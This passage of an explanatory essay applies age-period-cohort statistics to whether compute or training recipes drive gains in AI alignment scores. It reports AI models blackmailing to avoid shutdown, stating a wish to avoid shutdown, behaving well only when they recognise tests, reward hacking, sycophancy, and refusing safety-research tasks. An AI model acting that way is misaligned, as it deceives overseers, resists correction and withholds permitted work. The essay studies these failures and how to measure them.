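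The last row matters most in practice, because analysts commonly divide each variable by its spread before using ridge regression or principal components. On a perfect trend, dividing by the spread amounts to assuming, without evidence from the models, that compute and recipes each account for half of the yearly fall, or 0.3 points each.

No choice of units makes u positive. Scale and recipes both rise while the score falls, so the smallest solution always attributes part of the fall to each. The analyst has therefore ruled out story B before looking at any data.

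Ridge regression is also risky when models scatter around the trend. Suppose an analyst has 20 models with a correlation of 0.95 between scale and recipe efficiency, rescales both variables and adds a ridge penalty of 1. The fit keeps 97.5 per cent of the sum of the two effects but only half of the difference between them, because the data contain much less information about the difference. If story B is true and scale and recipe efficiency vary in the ratio 0.7 to 0.5, the estimate of u is −0.08 even when the scores contain no error. An ordinary regression on the same data would return the correct +0.25.

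Ridge regression is a sensible way to predict the score of the next on-trend model, because that score depends almost entirely on the sum of the compute and recipe effects. Analysts should not use it to decide whether compute or recipes caused the gains. An analyst who thinks that extra compute cannot make models worse should state that assumption and use it to constrain the sign of the compute effect.

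### Treating effects as random

The fourth method is the hierarchical age-period-cohort model, which Yang and Land also promoted. The researcher estimates a curve for age in the usual way but gives each period and each cohort a random effect, which is a deviation assumed to come from a bell curve centred on zero. In other fields, random effects work well for groups such as schools or neighbourhoods, because they pull uncertain estimates for small groups towards the average.

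Software that fits age, period and cohort models with random effects returns estimates without any warning, and some researchers have concluded that the random effects solve the identification problem. Luo and Hodges show that they make it worse. For a three-by-three table, the usual model's design matrix has nine columns, of which only eight are independent. Making cohort random adds a tenth column and making period random as well adds an eleventh, but still only eight are independent. The software can return a single answer because it minimises the misfit plus a penalty on the squared random effects, and the penalty determines which answer that is. With one random effect, the penalty sets that effect's slope to exactly zero. With two, the slopes depend on how curved each true effect is.

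When period and cohort are both random effects, the estimated cohort slope is usually near zero. Matsumoto (2023), in *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis*, explains why. A table always has more cohorts than periods, so a cohort trend has a larger sum of squares than a period trend with the same slope. With ten ages and ten periods there are 19 cohorts, and the sum is about seven times as large. The estimator penalizes large sums of squares, so it flattens the cohort trend.

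Fosse and Winship applied the method to three outcomes in the General Social Survey for 1972 to 2016: whether people had no party affiliation, whether they trusted others, and how many of ten vocabulary questions they answered correctly. All three showed cohort effects that fluctuated around a flat line, but the model gives this result almost regardless of the data. Fosse and Winship say their estimates are nearly identical to those from a model that sets the cohort slope to zero. A flat cohort trend would otherwise be an important finding, since sociologists such as Ryder thought that new generations drive much social change.

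The answer also depends on which effects the researcher makes random. Luo and Hodges tried six combinations of fixed and random effects on about 54,700 survey responses on happiness. When cohort was random, older and younger cohorts appeared about equally happy, and happiness rose again in later life. When cohort was fixed, younger cohorts appeared less happy, and happiness followed an inverted U over the lifetime.

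Matsumoto tested three methods of this family on 13 artificial datasets with known slopes. A random effects model and a ridge model that resembles the intrinsic estimator each recovered the true slopes in 4 cases. A random walk model, which penalises differences between neighbouring groups instead of the size of each effect, recovered them in 10. In the failures, the estimated cohort slope was close to zero.

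The random walk model's success may not carry over to real data. Some of the 13 cases, such as a rise with period alone and equal rises with age and cohort, produce the same straight-line trends in the data. Matsumoto made them distinguishable by adding a zigzag to every effect that had a slope and to no others. In real data, slopes and zigzags may occur in different effects. For example, a steady improvement in childhood nutrition could produce a smooth cohort trend while recessions produced zigzags in period.

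In the AI case, an analyst might regress alignment scores on compute with a random effect for each recipe generation. With one model per generation, as in the invented company, the penalty is smallest when the generation effects have no trend, so the regression attributes the whole fall in scores to compute, and u is −0.86. This would suggest that scaling up makes models much safer and that successive recipes differ only by chance.

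Having several models of different sizes in each generation would reduce the problem but not remove it. The estimate would then be a weighted average of the comparison between sizes within a generation, which in story B gives the correct +0.25, and the comparison between generations' averages, which gives −0.86. The estimated effect of compute turns negative once the comparison between generations has more than about 23 per cent of the weight, and that weight grows as the scores within each generation get noisier. The analyst can avoid this by giving each generation its own unpenalised intercept, so that only the comparisons within generations determine u.

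When random effects are used for developers, the penalty has no slope to flatten, because developers have no natural order. But the model assumes that a developer's general quality is unrelated to how much compute it uses, so it is exposed to the selection bias that Whitfill described. Neither a fixed nor a random developer effect separates scale from recipe, because the two have usually advanced together within each company.

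Random effects are still useful for variation unrelated to the trend, such as differences between test questions or between repeated runs of the same test. For recipe generations, they remove the trend the analyst wants to measure.

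## Can assumptions about direction and size narrow the answer?

Each method in the previous section needs an exact assumption, such as that two recipes are identical, to produce a single estimate. An analyst can assume less, for instance only that better recipes do not make models behave worse, and accept a range of answers. Economists call this partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes it as the case where data and assumptions confine a quantity to a set smaller than the range of logical possibilities but larger than a single point.

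Manski's basic example is missing survey answers. Suppose 80 per cent of the people in a survey answer a yes-or-no question, and half of them, or 40 per cent of the whole sample, say yes. The true share is 40 per cent if everyone who didn't answer would have said no, and 60 per cent if they would all have said yes. A larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow this range. Assuming that the people who didn't answer resemble those who did gives a single figure of 50 per cent, but Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that deserve less belief, a trade-off he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

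### Cutting down the solution line

Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, applied this idea to the age-period-cohort problem. They start from the line of solutions, which they call the solution line. In one of their examples the age and period slopes sum to 3 and the period and cohort slopes to −2, which gives a line through these points:

| Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope |
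|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −5 |
| 1 | 2 | −4 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | −2 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher has good reason to think that the age slope is between 0 and 2. That leaves only the part of the line covered by the top three rows, so the period slope is between 1 and 3 and the cohort slope is between −5 and −3. The cohort slope must then be negative, even though the researcher assumed nothing about it.

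An assumption about sign alone is weaker. If the age slope is at least 0, the cohort slope is at least −5, with no upper limit. A second sign assumption gives a finite range only if it sets an upper limit. If the period slope is also at least 0, the cohort slope must lie between −5 and −2. Assuming instead that the cohort slope is at least 0 leaves the bottom row and the values beyond it, still with no upper limit.

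Assumptions about shape use the bends in each effect, which the data do determine. In another of the paper's examples, the researcher believes that the age effect never falls from one age group to the next. Its steepest drop, measured relative to its unknown straight line, is 2, so the slope of that line must be at least 2 to cancel the drop.

A limit on size can also replace an equality constraint. *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (2026), which concerns surveys that interview the same people repeatedly, assumes that successive groups of recruits differ by no more than a set amount per period. The answer is then a range that widens as the permitted difference grows.

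Assumptions about sign can also decide the answer in advance. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) assumes that exclusion rises with age, falls over time and falls from one cohort to the next, then calculates the largest and smallest slopes consistent with those assumptions. The assumptions are plausible and the limits on size are informative, but the study is not evidence that later cohorts are less excluded.

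### Prostate cancer

Fosse and Winship tried their method on prostate cancer diagnoses among white and black men aged 40 to 89 in nine areas of the United States, from 1973 to 2013. The outcome was the logarithm of the diagnosis rate. In the units of their model, the age and period slopes sum to 7.3, and the period and cohort slopes sum to 1.5.

They made two assumptions. The first was that the risk never falls between ages 40 and 85, since harmful exposures accumulate and cells become worse at repairing themselves. Given the bends in the age effect, this requires an age slope of at least 8.1. The second was that the period effect rose or stayed level in at least one step, because screening improved. This requires a period slope of at least −4.5.

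| Slope | With the age assumption | With both assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 8.1 or more | 8.1 to 11.8 |
| Period | −0.8 or less | −4.5 to −0.8 |
| Cohort | 2.2 or more | 2.2 to 5.9 |

The age assumption alone determines the signs of the other two slopes. After adding the bends back, Fosse and Winship found that the period effect stayed fairly flat until the early 1990s and then fell, while the cohort effect rose strongly starting with men born in the 1920s. They suggest that fewer men in the later cohorts died early of preventable diseases.

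The period result is less secure than it looks in the table. The period slope is negative only if the age slope exceeds 7.3, and the minimum of 8.1 comes from a single pair of neighbouring age groups, the pair with the steepest drop. The assumption is also about risk, but the registries record diagnoses. If doctors tested the oldest men less often, diagnoses could fall with age while the risk kept rising, and the true age slope could be below 8.1. The cohort result is more secure because it holds for any age slope above 5.9.

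### Limits for the invented company

The invented company's four releases also leave a line of solutions,

0.7u + 0.5w = −0.6

where u is again the effect of tenfold compute and w that of a tenfold gain in recipe efficiency. Rearranging gives u = −(0.6 + 0.5w) / 0.7, so a stronger recipe effect (a more negative w) means a higher u.

Suppose newer recipes never worsen the score, so w is at most 0. Then u is at least −0.86, so it could still be negative or positive. Both story A (w = −0.5) and story B (w = −1.55) satisfy the assumption. To determine the sign of u, the analyst must also assume a limit on how much newer recipes can have improved the score.

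| Assumption about w | Range for u | Score of the year 3 recipe with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0 | −0.86 or higher | 7.34 or higher |
| Between −1 and 0 | −0.86 to −0.14 | 7.34 to 8.06 |
| Between −1.2 and 0 | −0.86 to 0 | 7.34 to 8.20 |
| Between −1.5 and 0 | −0.86 to +0.21 | 7.34 to 8.41 |

The year 3 model scores 8.20, so scaling up helps under the second assumption and may hurt under the last. The effect of scaling changes sign at w = −1.2, where recipes lower the score by 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 points a year, which is the whole fall. If recipes lowered the score by more than that, the extra compute must have been making the models worse.

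The tipping point of −1.2 depends on how fast recipe efficiency grows, and published estimates run from 0.2 to 1.8 factors of ten a year. If the true rate were 1.0 instead of 0.5, the tipping point would be −0.6, and limiting w to between −1 and 0 would allow u to be as high as +0.57. Stating the limit in points of the score is safer. Scaling up helps if better recipes lowered the score by less than 0.6 points a year, whatever the units of recipe efficiency.

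Fosse and Winship warn that bounds are too narrow if they ignore sampling error. With 8,000 test conversations for each model, the yearly trend has a standard error of about 0.13 points. Allowing two standard errors either way, a w between −1 and 0 gives a range of roughly −1.2 to +0.2, instead of −0.86 to −0.14. The company would need more than 50,000 conversations per model for this assumption to determine the sign.

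### Which assumptions are defensible?

The assumption that newer recipes never worsen the score has clear exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for passing a check without doing the task, for example by writing code that only satisfies the tests. A recipe that relies more on such training could make a model more capable but less honest. Developers have reported some reversals in alignment scores.

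The assumption that w is at most 0 concerns the average effect of recipe progress along the trend, so one bad update does not refute it. A lasting shift towards training that rewards shortcuts could. Although this assumption has the best-known exceptions, its failure would not make scaling look more dangerous. If w were +0.5, u would be −1.21, because compute would have had to offset the damage done by the recipes as well as produce the whole improvement.

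That depends on the other limit, the most that recipes can have improved the score, which is much harder to defend. Developers design safety training to reduce unwanted behaviour, and a single new technique might remove a large share of it. The score is a percentage, so a model with the year 3 recipe and year 0 compute cannot score below zero, but this gives only a very loose limit. If the straight-line model holds that far, w is at least −6.7 and u at most +3.9.

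Outside evidence can supply a tighter limit. Fosse and Winship studied vocabulary scores among white American men aged 30 and over. They first assumed only that vocabulary does not decline with age, which gave a cohort slope of at least 0.51 but no upper limit. They then estimated a slope of 0.89 from a model in which generations differ through their years of schooling. Later generations also read less, which should lower their scores, so Fosse and Winship treated 0.89 as the maximum. An AI company could find a similar limit for w by training its old and new recipes with the same compute.

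Assuming that extra compute never makes models worse would also give w a finite range, from −1.2 to 0. But the analyst would then have assumed the answer to the main question, as in the study of digital exclusion.

### When the date has an effect of its own

The bounds so far assume that only compute and recipes change the score. Revised tests and developers' familiarity with published ones can change it too. With d for the yearly change from such causes, the equation becomes

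0.7u + 0.5w + d = −0.6

and the line of solutions becomes a plane. Each 0.1 points of d moves both ends of the range for u by 0.14 in the opposite direction. If w lies between −1 and 0 and familiarity with the test lowers the score by 0.2 points a year, u lies between −0.57 and +0.14. Even 0.1 points a year would be enough to leave the sign of u in doubt.

Running every model on the same questions on the same day removes the effect of changed tests, but some models may still recognise a test and behave well only during it. This effect varies with the date and is part of d if a model recognises the test because its training text describes it, but it is part of u and w if the model does so because it reasons better. In the second case, the bounds on u may be correct for the score but wrong about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

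Comparing groups can remove some of these effects. In *Cross-Group Differences in Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, Gowen, Fosse and Winship (2023) studied the pay gap between American men and women from 1975 to 2018 by placing limits on the differences between the sexes. They argue that such limits are sometimes easier to defend than limits on each group's pay. Assuming that age affects men's and women's pay equally would have given a single answer, but they considered that assumption unrealistic. Under their weaker assumptions, new cohorts drove women's progress, and period effects have partly offset it since the 1990s.

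Suppose a second company's models take the same tests, but its compute grows by only 0.3 factors of ten a year and its score falls by 0.5 points a year. If d is the same for both companies, it cancels when the analyst subtracts one trend from the other. If the contributions of the two companies' recipes also differ by at most 0.05 points a year, then 0.4u lies between −0.15 and −0.05, so u lies between −0.38 and −0.13. This range requires no limit on how much the recipes helped overall, but it does assume that the two companies' recipes improved behaviour at nearly the same pace.

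### Are bounds only as good as their premises?

Fosse and Winship concede that the data cannot verify their constraints and that a flawed theory of ageing would give misleading bounds. In the invented example, moving the limit on w from −1 to −1.5 changes the conclusion from "scaling helps" to "scaling may do harm". The releases in the series fit both limits equally well, so an analyst could choose the limit that gives a preferred answer. The range can also look more precise than it is. Fosse and Winship mark the midpoints of their bounds on their graphs, but nothing in the data makes the middle of a range more likely than its ends.

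Defenders of bounds reply that readers can see the assumptions especially clearly, and *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* recommends bounding to psychologists for this reason. A reader who rejects a limit of −1 on w can put in another value and recalculate, which is much harder with a ridge penalty. Reporting the tipping point makes this easier still, because the reader then only has to judge whether recipes could have lowered the score by more than 0.6 points a year.

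Fosse and Winship note that the data can also contradict a set of assumptions, so that no part of the solution line satisfies all of them. For example, the four releases rule out assuming both that w is at least −0.6 and that extra compute never helps, because a w of −0.6 or higher implies a u of −0.43 or lower. New models provide a stricter test. If w lies between −1 and 0, the year 3 recipe with ten times the compute should score between 7.34 and 8.06, so a well-measured score of 8.4 would show that the assumption was wrong.

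Other critics find the ranges too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran helped to propose worst-case calculations for missing survey answers in 1954, but later dismissed the results for this reason. Manski replies that a decision-maker can act on a range without choosing one value from it. He recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the action whose worst shortfall from the best possible outcome is smallest. Suppose the company cares only about the alignment score, where higher is worse, and believes that w lies between −1.5 and 0. Scaling up could worsen the score by at most 0.21, while not scaling up could forgo an improvement of 0.86, so the rule favours scaling up. If w could be as low as −3, scaling up might worsen the score by 1.29, and the rule would favour not scaling up. The recommendation changes when the lower limit for w is −2.4, or closer to zero if the company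 thinks a point of harm is worse than a point of lost improvement.

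## Can training records and experiments separate what release data cannot?

Every method so far relies on the scores of existing models and an added assumption. Developers know how they trained each model, so they can replace the release date with a record of what changed between models. They can also train new models that depart from the release trend.

### Replacing a date with its causes

Demographers sometimes replace a date with another variable too. In 1977 the sociologist George Farkas studied women's employment by age and cohort, using the unemployment rate in place of the period. Unemployment rises and falls, so a regression can separate it from age and cohort. Fosse and Winship point out that the substitution fails if the substitute changes linearly with the date, because it is then only the date in different units.

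In 1985 the economists James Heckman and Richard Robb blamed the identification problem on analysts who "want something for nothing", meaning they want to break down the data without any knowledge of the subject. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification of Age–Period–Cohort Models*, Winship and Harding (2008) quote them with approval and develop the use of measured causes into a general method.

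Their method relies on a result by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who illustrated it with smoking. Suppose an unmeasured gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer, so that simply comparing smokers with non-smokers is misleading. If smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, researchers can estimate how much tar smoking adds, and then how much extra cancer goes with more tar among people who smoke the same amount. Multiplying the two gives the effect of smoking on cancer.

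Applied to period, the two steps are

M = b·P + other influences

Y = α·A + γ·C + c·M + error

where M is a measured cause that changes with the date, such as unemployment. The period effect is b·c. Period is missing from the second equation, and this omission is the constraint. It is valid only if the measured causes carry the whole effect of period. With several causes, the analyst adds up the products. Winship and Harding show that only one of the three variables needs this complete coverage, since the other two can enter the equation directly.

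They tried the method on political alienation among Americans. Their model has seven measured causes, including the Watergate scandal, whether the president was a Republican, the unemployment rate and education. Education is especially useful because it varies among people of the same age and cohort. The model had 62 more restrictions than it needed for identification, so they could test it against the data. It fitted well. Period effects were the main reason that alienation changed.

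However, the test cannot detect a missed cause that grows steadily, because age and cohort together can absorb any straight line in period. If the missed cause instead jumps or bends at some date, period will still matter after the researchers control for M, and the model will fit badly.

### When a cause is missing

Suppose the outcome in the nine-cell table rises by 1 each period because rising prices add 0.6 and worsening pollution adds 0.4. A researcher measures only prices, which also vary a little around their trend. The regression correctly estimates the price effect as 0.6 per period. But pollution rises steadily with period, which equals age plus cohort, so the regression attributes its trend to those two variables and adds 0.4 to each of their slopes. The estimates are 0.4 for age, 0.6 for period and 0.4 for cohort, when the true values are 0, 1 and 0.

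This is the shift by v from the original proof, with v equal to the effect of the missing cause. Fitting a model with incomplete causes therefore selects a point on the line of solutions, as the other constraints do. The advantage is that the researcher knows the error depends on the missing effect and can ask how large that effect could plausibly be.

Leaving out a mechanism can bias the estimates enough to matter. In *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach*, Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues (2017) simulated deaths from cardiovascular disease among 100,000 people aged 40 to 95 between 1990 and 2015, repeating the simulation 1,000 times. Period acted through body mass, smoking, statin treatment and a fourth factor representing everything researchers would fail to measure, which accounted for about 40 per cent of the period effect. When they left out the fourth factor, a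 weak advantage for later cohorts appeared strong, because the regression treated improvements that had reached everyone as effects of birth date.

Leaving out body mass pushed the estimates the other way because rising weight had increased mortality. Errors from several missing causes can therefore partly cancel. Bijlsma and colleagues also simulated a gene that raised body mass, smoking and mortality. Not controlling for the gene biased all three effects, even though the model included every period cause. They think researchers are unlikely to find a complete set of causes for even one of the three variables in a realistic study.

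### The prices of old machines

Economists met the same identity in the prices of used machines, where the year of sale equals the machine's vintage (the year it first came on the market) plus its age. An old truck is cheaper because it is worn and because newer trucks are better, and the general price of trucks also changes. In 1971 the economist Robert Hall fitted effects of date, age and vintage to second-hand truck prices. He could estimate how far each vintage departed from the average rate of technical progress, but not that average rate itself. *Empirical Studies of Depreciation* (Jorgenson, 1996) treats Hall's model as a common basis for later research on depreciation and quality-adjusted prices.

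Economists could go further with computers, because a computer's quality depends largely on its specifications. Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport (1993), in *Econometric Estimates of Prices Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s*, collected 1,883 observations of models on sale from 1989 to 1992. The average list price fell from $4,616 to $3,378, while average memory nearly quadrupled and average processor speed rose by about 80 per cent. They regressed the logarithm of price on speed, memory, disk capacity, size, weight, brand, year of observation and the model's age. If the specifications capture what makes newer vintages better, vintage should have no further effect, so the analyst can omit it and separate the effects of date and age.

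Berndt and colleagues could check for leftover vintage effects, since bends in the vintage trend can be estimated. For laptops and other mobile computers, leaving out vintage worsened the fit no more than chance would explain. Prices adjusted for quality fell by about 24 per cent a year, compared with 11 per cent for the simple average. Berndt and colleagues call the absence of leftover vintage effects a necessary condition, but it is not sufficient. If some unmeasured quality, such as reliability, had added 5 per cent to the value of each successive vintage, the test would not have detected it. The regression would have understated the yearly price fall by about 5 percentage points and made age seem to lower prices by the same amount.

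The analysis of desktop computers failed at an earlier stage. The value buyers placed on each specification changed so much from year to year that no single equation fitted all four years. The coefficients on memory switched signs between 1989 and 1992. Adding measured causes therefore does not help much if their effects change over the period of study.

Records can also remove the exact dependence among age, period and cohort. *Structural Estimates of Depreciation* uses data that record each vehicle's age separately from the gap between its model year and resale year, which makes the effects of age, date and vintage all identifiable. Vehicles of the same model year share a design but can differ in age at a given resale date. A training recipe is also a design, which a developer can reuse at another time or with a different amount of compute.

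### What developers know about their models

The AI version of the computer-price regression would replace release date with the features of each model's training, but outsiders know few of them. Developers that publish a model's weights often state its size, the amount of training text and the main steps of post-training, which is enough to estimate compute. Developers of closed models rarely publish these figures, so for the leading models of 2026 an analyst must often use rough outside estimates of compute or leave it out. Usually only the developer knows the mixture of training data, the amount of each kind of post-training, and which changes it tried and dropped.

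Anthropic has described two such changes to its Claude models. One was meant to reduce agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own harms people to serve its aims, for example by blackmailing someone who plans to shut it down. According to *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, the company created new training material, including example responses, prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for the system that assigns rewards. The rate of agentic misalignment in tests fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and stayed there.

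This is much better evidence about causes than a release date, since the change targeted a specific failure and the score for that failure fell sharply. But it still compares two finished models. Sonnet 4.5 presumably differed from its predecessors in other ways, and the essay reports no version of it trained without the new material. Anthropic could partly allow for this by comparing the targeted failure with failures that the material did not address. If extra compute or a generally better recipe lowers every kind of failure by a similar amount, subtracting the average fall in the others leaves the effect of the material. A fall to zero also doesn't show whether the model learned a general lesson or only how to handle situations like those in the tests.

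The other change concerned Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later. Anthropic found that one dataset made the model much more likely to notice that it was being tested, and removed that dataset. The finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned in them. If awareness had been hiding a great deal of misbehaviour, reducing it should have raised the measured rate. The rate fell, so either awareness had hidden little or other improvements outweighed the effect. The essay concludes that awareness plays a fairly minor part in Anthropic's progress, and draws no conclusion about other companies' models.

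Partial records can still give the wrong sign for the effect of compute. In story B, extra compute makes the invented company's models worse, raising the score by 0.175 points a year, while better recipes lower it by 0.775. The score therefore falls by 0.6 points a year. Suppose the company knows that its new safety data lowered the score by 0.4 points a year. An analyst who attributes the remaining fall of 0.2 points to compute, which grows by 0.7 powers of ten a year, estimates that ten times the compute changes the score by −0.29. The true effect is +0.25. The analyst gets the right sign only if the records account for more than 0.6 of the 0.775 points, or about 77 per cent of the recipes' effect.

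The timing of the recorded changes also matters. If the company had added the same amount of safety data every year, the data would have risen in step with compute, and a regression could not separate their effects. Uneven additions are more informative because, if the data caused the score to fall, the score should fall unevenly too.

### Training the missing model

AI developers can train the combinations missing from their data, such as an old recipe with modern compute or a new recipe with old compute, whereas demographers cannot create the people missing from their tables. The invented company's first model (year 0) and last model (year 3) differ in both compute and recipe, so they fill two opposite corners of a two-by-two table. The last model had 126 times the compute of the first, or 2.1 factors of ten.

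| | Year 0 compute | Year 3 compute |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 recipe | 10.0 (released) | 8.95 in story A, 10.53 in story B |
| Year 3 recipe | 9.25 in story A, 7.68 in story B | 8.2 (released) |

In both stories, the effects of compute and recipe add up. Their predictions for each missing cell differ by about 1.6 points, so the company could find out which is right by testing either missing model on 8,000 conversations.

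One of the missing models, the old recipe trained with year 3 compute, would take as much compute as the company's flagship, and nobody would want to use it. The other, the new recipe trained with year 0 compute, would take less than 1 per cent as much. The second model would also be more informative, because comparing it with the flagship shows what extra compute did under the recipe that the company plans to scale up. In story B, the score rises from 7.68 to 8.2, or by 0.25 for each tenfold increase in compute.

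The company needs the expensive model only to find out whether the effects of compute and recipe are additive. Suppose that in story C the new safety training works well only on large models. The year 0 recipe scores 10.0 with little compute and 10.5 with a lot, while the year 3 recipe scores 9.9 with little compute and 8.2 with a lot. The table below gives the change in score for each comparison.

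| Comparison | Story A | Story B | Story C |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute, year 0 recipe | −1.05 | +0.53 | +0.5 |
| More compute, year 3 recipe | −1.05 | +0.53 | −1.7 |
| Newer recipe, year 0 compute | −0.75 | −2.33 | −0.1 |
| Newer recipe, year 3 compute | −0.75 | −2.33 | −2.3 |
| Difference between the two compute effects | 0 | 0 | −2.2 |

The last row tests additivity. Statisticians call a nonzero difference an interaction. In story C, the 1.8-point improvement has no unique split between compute and recipe, because the split depends on the order of the changes. If the company had scaled up first, compute would have added 0.5 points and the recipe would have removed 2.3. If it had changed the recipe first, the recipe would have removed 0.1 points and compute 1.7. Both descriptions are correct, and more data would give no reason to prefer either.

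With equally precise scores in all four cells, the estimated interaction has twice the standard error of the average effect of compute, so the company needs four times as many test conversations to measure it as precisely. More conversations don't reduce the differences between training runs. If two runs of the same recipe with the same compute can produce scores half a point apart, the company has to repeat some runs, which is practical only for the small models.

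"The same recipe" also needs a definition when the amount of compute changes. Developers normally adjust a model's settings to its size, and an old recipe with its original settings may do badly at a scale it wasn't designed for. For safety training, the company could give the large model the same number of examples as the small one, or keep safety examples the same proportion of training. These choices define different effects of compute, and the company should choose the one that matches how it would scale up.

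A cheaper experiment changes only part of the recipe. The company could apply the old post-training to one copy of a pretrained model and the new post-training to another, which would isolate the contribution of post-training without a second pretraining run. Anthropic could test its training material meant to reduce agentic misalignment by training two copies that differ only in whether they received it.

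### The effect of capability itself

Even data from all four cells would not identify the separate effect of capability, bK, because K = S + Q holds for every model. Measured causes can help because Winship and Harding's method needs them to cover only one of the three variables completely.

Capability could lower an alignment score by helping models recognise tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that story A is true, that each factor of ten in effective compute raises the share of tests a model recognises by 5 percentage points, and that each of those points lowers the measured score by 0.06. Recognition then lowers the score by 5 × 0.06 = 0.3 for each factor of ten. This 0.3 is more than half of the total effect of 0.5, and it would disappear in ordinary use.

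To estimate the figure of 0.06, researchers need to change test awareness without changing capability. They can remove a dataset, as Anthropic did, if they also train an otherwise identical model with the dataset included. They can also alter a model's internal activity directly. According to the essay, Anthropic examined the model's internals to estimate the effect of awareness. Estimating all of bK would be much harder, because greater capability also changes how well a model understands instructions, plans and judges consequences. Leaving out any of these would produce the bias that Bijlsma and colleagues found in their simulations.

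### Experiments on behaviour

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic came close to a full grid of model sizes and amounts of alignment training. They tested language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters at several stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. They could therefore vary either size or the amount of RLHF while holding the other fixed.

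Larger models were more likely to repeat a user's stated opinion back to them, which is called sycophancy, and RLHF did not remove this tendency. More RLHF also made models more likely to say that they wanted to avoid being shut down. On these tests, both greater scale and more RLHF could make answers worse, so neither always improves behaviour.

The figures are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers varied the amount of one kind of post-training, whereas newer recipes also differ in kind. They mostly asked models about their views and preferences, and a model's answers may not match its behaviour on tasks. The effect of more reinforcement learning also seems to depend on the rest of the recipe. Early models trained with a lot of it, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often deceived testers or cheated on programming tasks, according to *Alignment is not solved*,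 but developers have since reduced such behaviour while continuing to increase reinforcement learning. If that account is right, the effects of training amount and recipe are not additive, and an estimate from 2022 cannot be applied to a 2026 recipe.

Researchers could also run alignment tests on the models in Patel and Han's grid at little extra cost, but those models are small and have had no safety training.

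### Small models and outside testers

Experiments on small models are useful only if those models misbehave in the same ways as large ones. A model has to be able to carry out a long task to sabotage one, and has to be able to tell tests from ordinary use to behave better during them. A small model without these abilities would score close to zero on measures of such behavior whatever the recipe, and a company might conclude that new safety training makes no difference when the old recipe would have failed badly at full scale.

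A developer can check for this by training the latest recipe at several scales, for example with a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the flagship's compute. Together, these three runs use about 11 per cent of the flagship's compute. If each tenfold step changes the score by about the same amount, the developer has some reason to extrapolate to the next model. A sudden change between the last two steps would suggest that the smaller models are a poor guide to larger ones. The runs cannot rule out a change that appears only in models larger than those tested, and safety researchers worry most about failures of that kind. The essay warns that present methods rely on people being able to read and understand what models do, which may stop being possible as models improve.

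Outsiders can rarely run these experiments. The UK's AI Security Institute placed each of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research (*Investigating models for misalignment*). It found none, but Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to do certain safety research tasks, citing concerns such as involvement in their own training.

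Testers with access only to the models can see that the two newer ones often refused, but not whether new data, more reinforcement learning or greater capability was the cause. To find the cause, AISI would need models that differ in only one part of their training, such as Sonnet 4.5 with and without the training material meant to reduce agentic misalignment, and only Anthropic could supply them. AISI also found that the models could still tell its safety scenarios from ordinary work when asked.

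## What do published claims that newer models are better aligned establish?

Most published claims that newer models are better aligned rest on comparisons of finished models, because few researchers can change one part of a model's training at a time. Such a comparison can still be informative if the models have something important in common, such as a developer, a release date or a test. The conclusions it supports about capability, compute or training recipes depend on what the models share and how they differ.

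### Anthropic's audits

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, relies mainly on automated audits. Researchers give an AI agent a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a model that faces shutdown unless it harms people. The agent tries to provoke the model under test into misbehaving, and another model grades the conversation. Leike calls these audits a very imperfect measure, but the best one available.

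In these audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much better aligned than Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released together in May. Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) did better still. Leike credits simple, targeted additions to the training material, which is a claim about the training recipe. But the audits compare whole releases, and many things besides safety training can change in six months. The step from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 also changes the model line, from Anthropic's middle one to its larger one. The audits therefore show the total improvement across one company's releases, from all causes combined.

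OpenAI's and Google's models also improved at about the same time, and Leike rates GPT-5.2 level with Opus 4.5. Anthropic's training material cannot have caused its rivals' improvement. The three companies may have adopted similar methods, or models in general may have become better at recognising an audit. If such shared causes affected all three companies' models equally, only the amount by which Anthropic's models improved more than its rivals' reflects something Anthropic alone did. The near-disappearance of blackmail and similar behaviour after Anthropic trained against it is better evidence for Leike's claim than the general trend is.

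An experiment can isolate the effect of the training recipe much better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and excessive agreement with users. Each agent trained the same target model for about 30 minutes on one processor, so differences in the results came from post-training. The best methods greatly reduced the failures, largely preserved general ability, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Compute for leading models grows by about that factor every year, so the result does not show that the methods would keep working for long.

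### Does alignment improve with capability?

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak makes the broader claim that "as models become more capable, they are also more aligned" on several measures, including how well they follow their developer's written specification. He calls the graphs fake because they show his intuitions rather than data.

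The claim fits both stories about the invented company, including story B, in which better recipes more than make up for the harm done by capability. Barak's proposals suggest he does not expect capability to be enough. He wants researchers to find ways to turn more compute into honesty and obedience to people's intentions, which would be unnecessary if extra compute reliably produced both.

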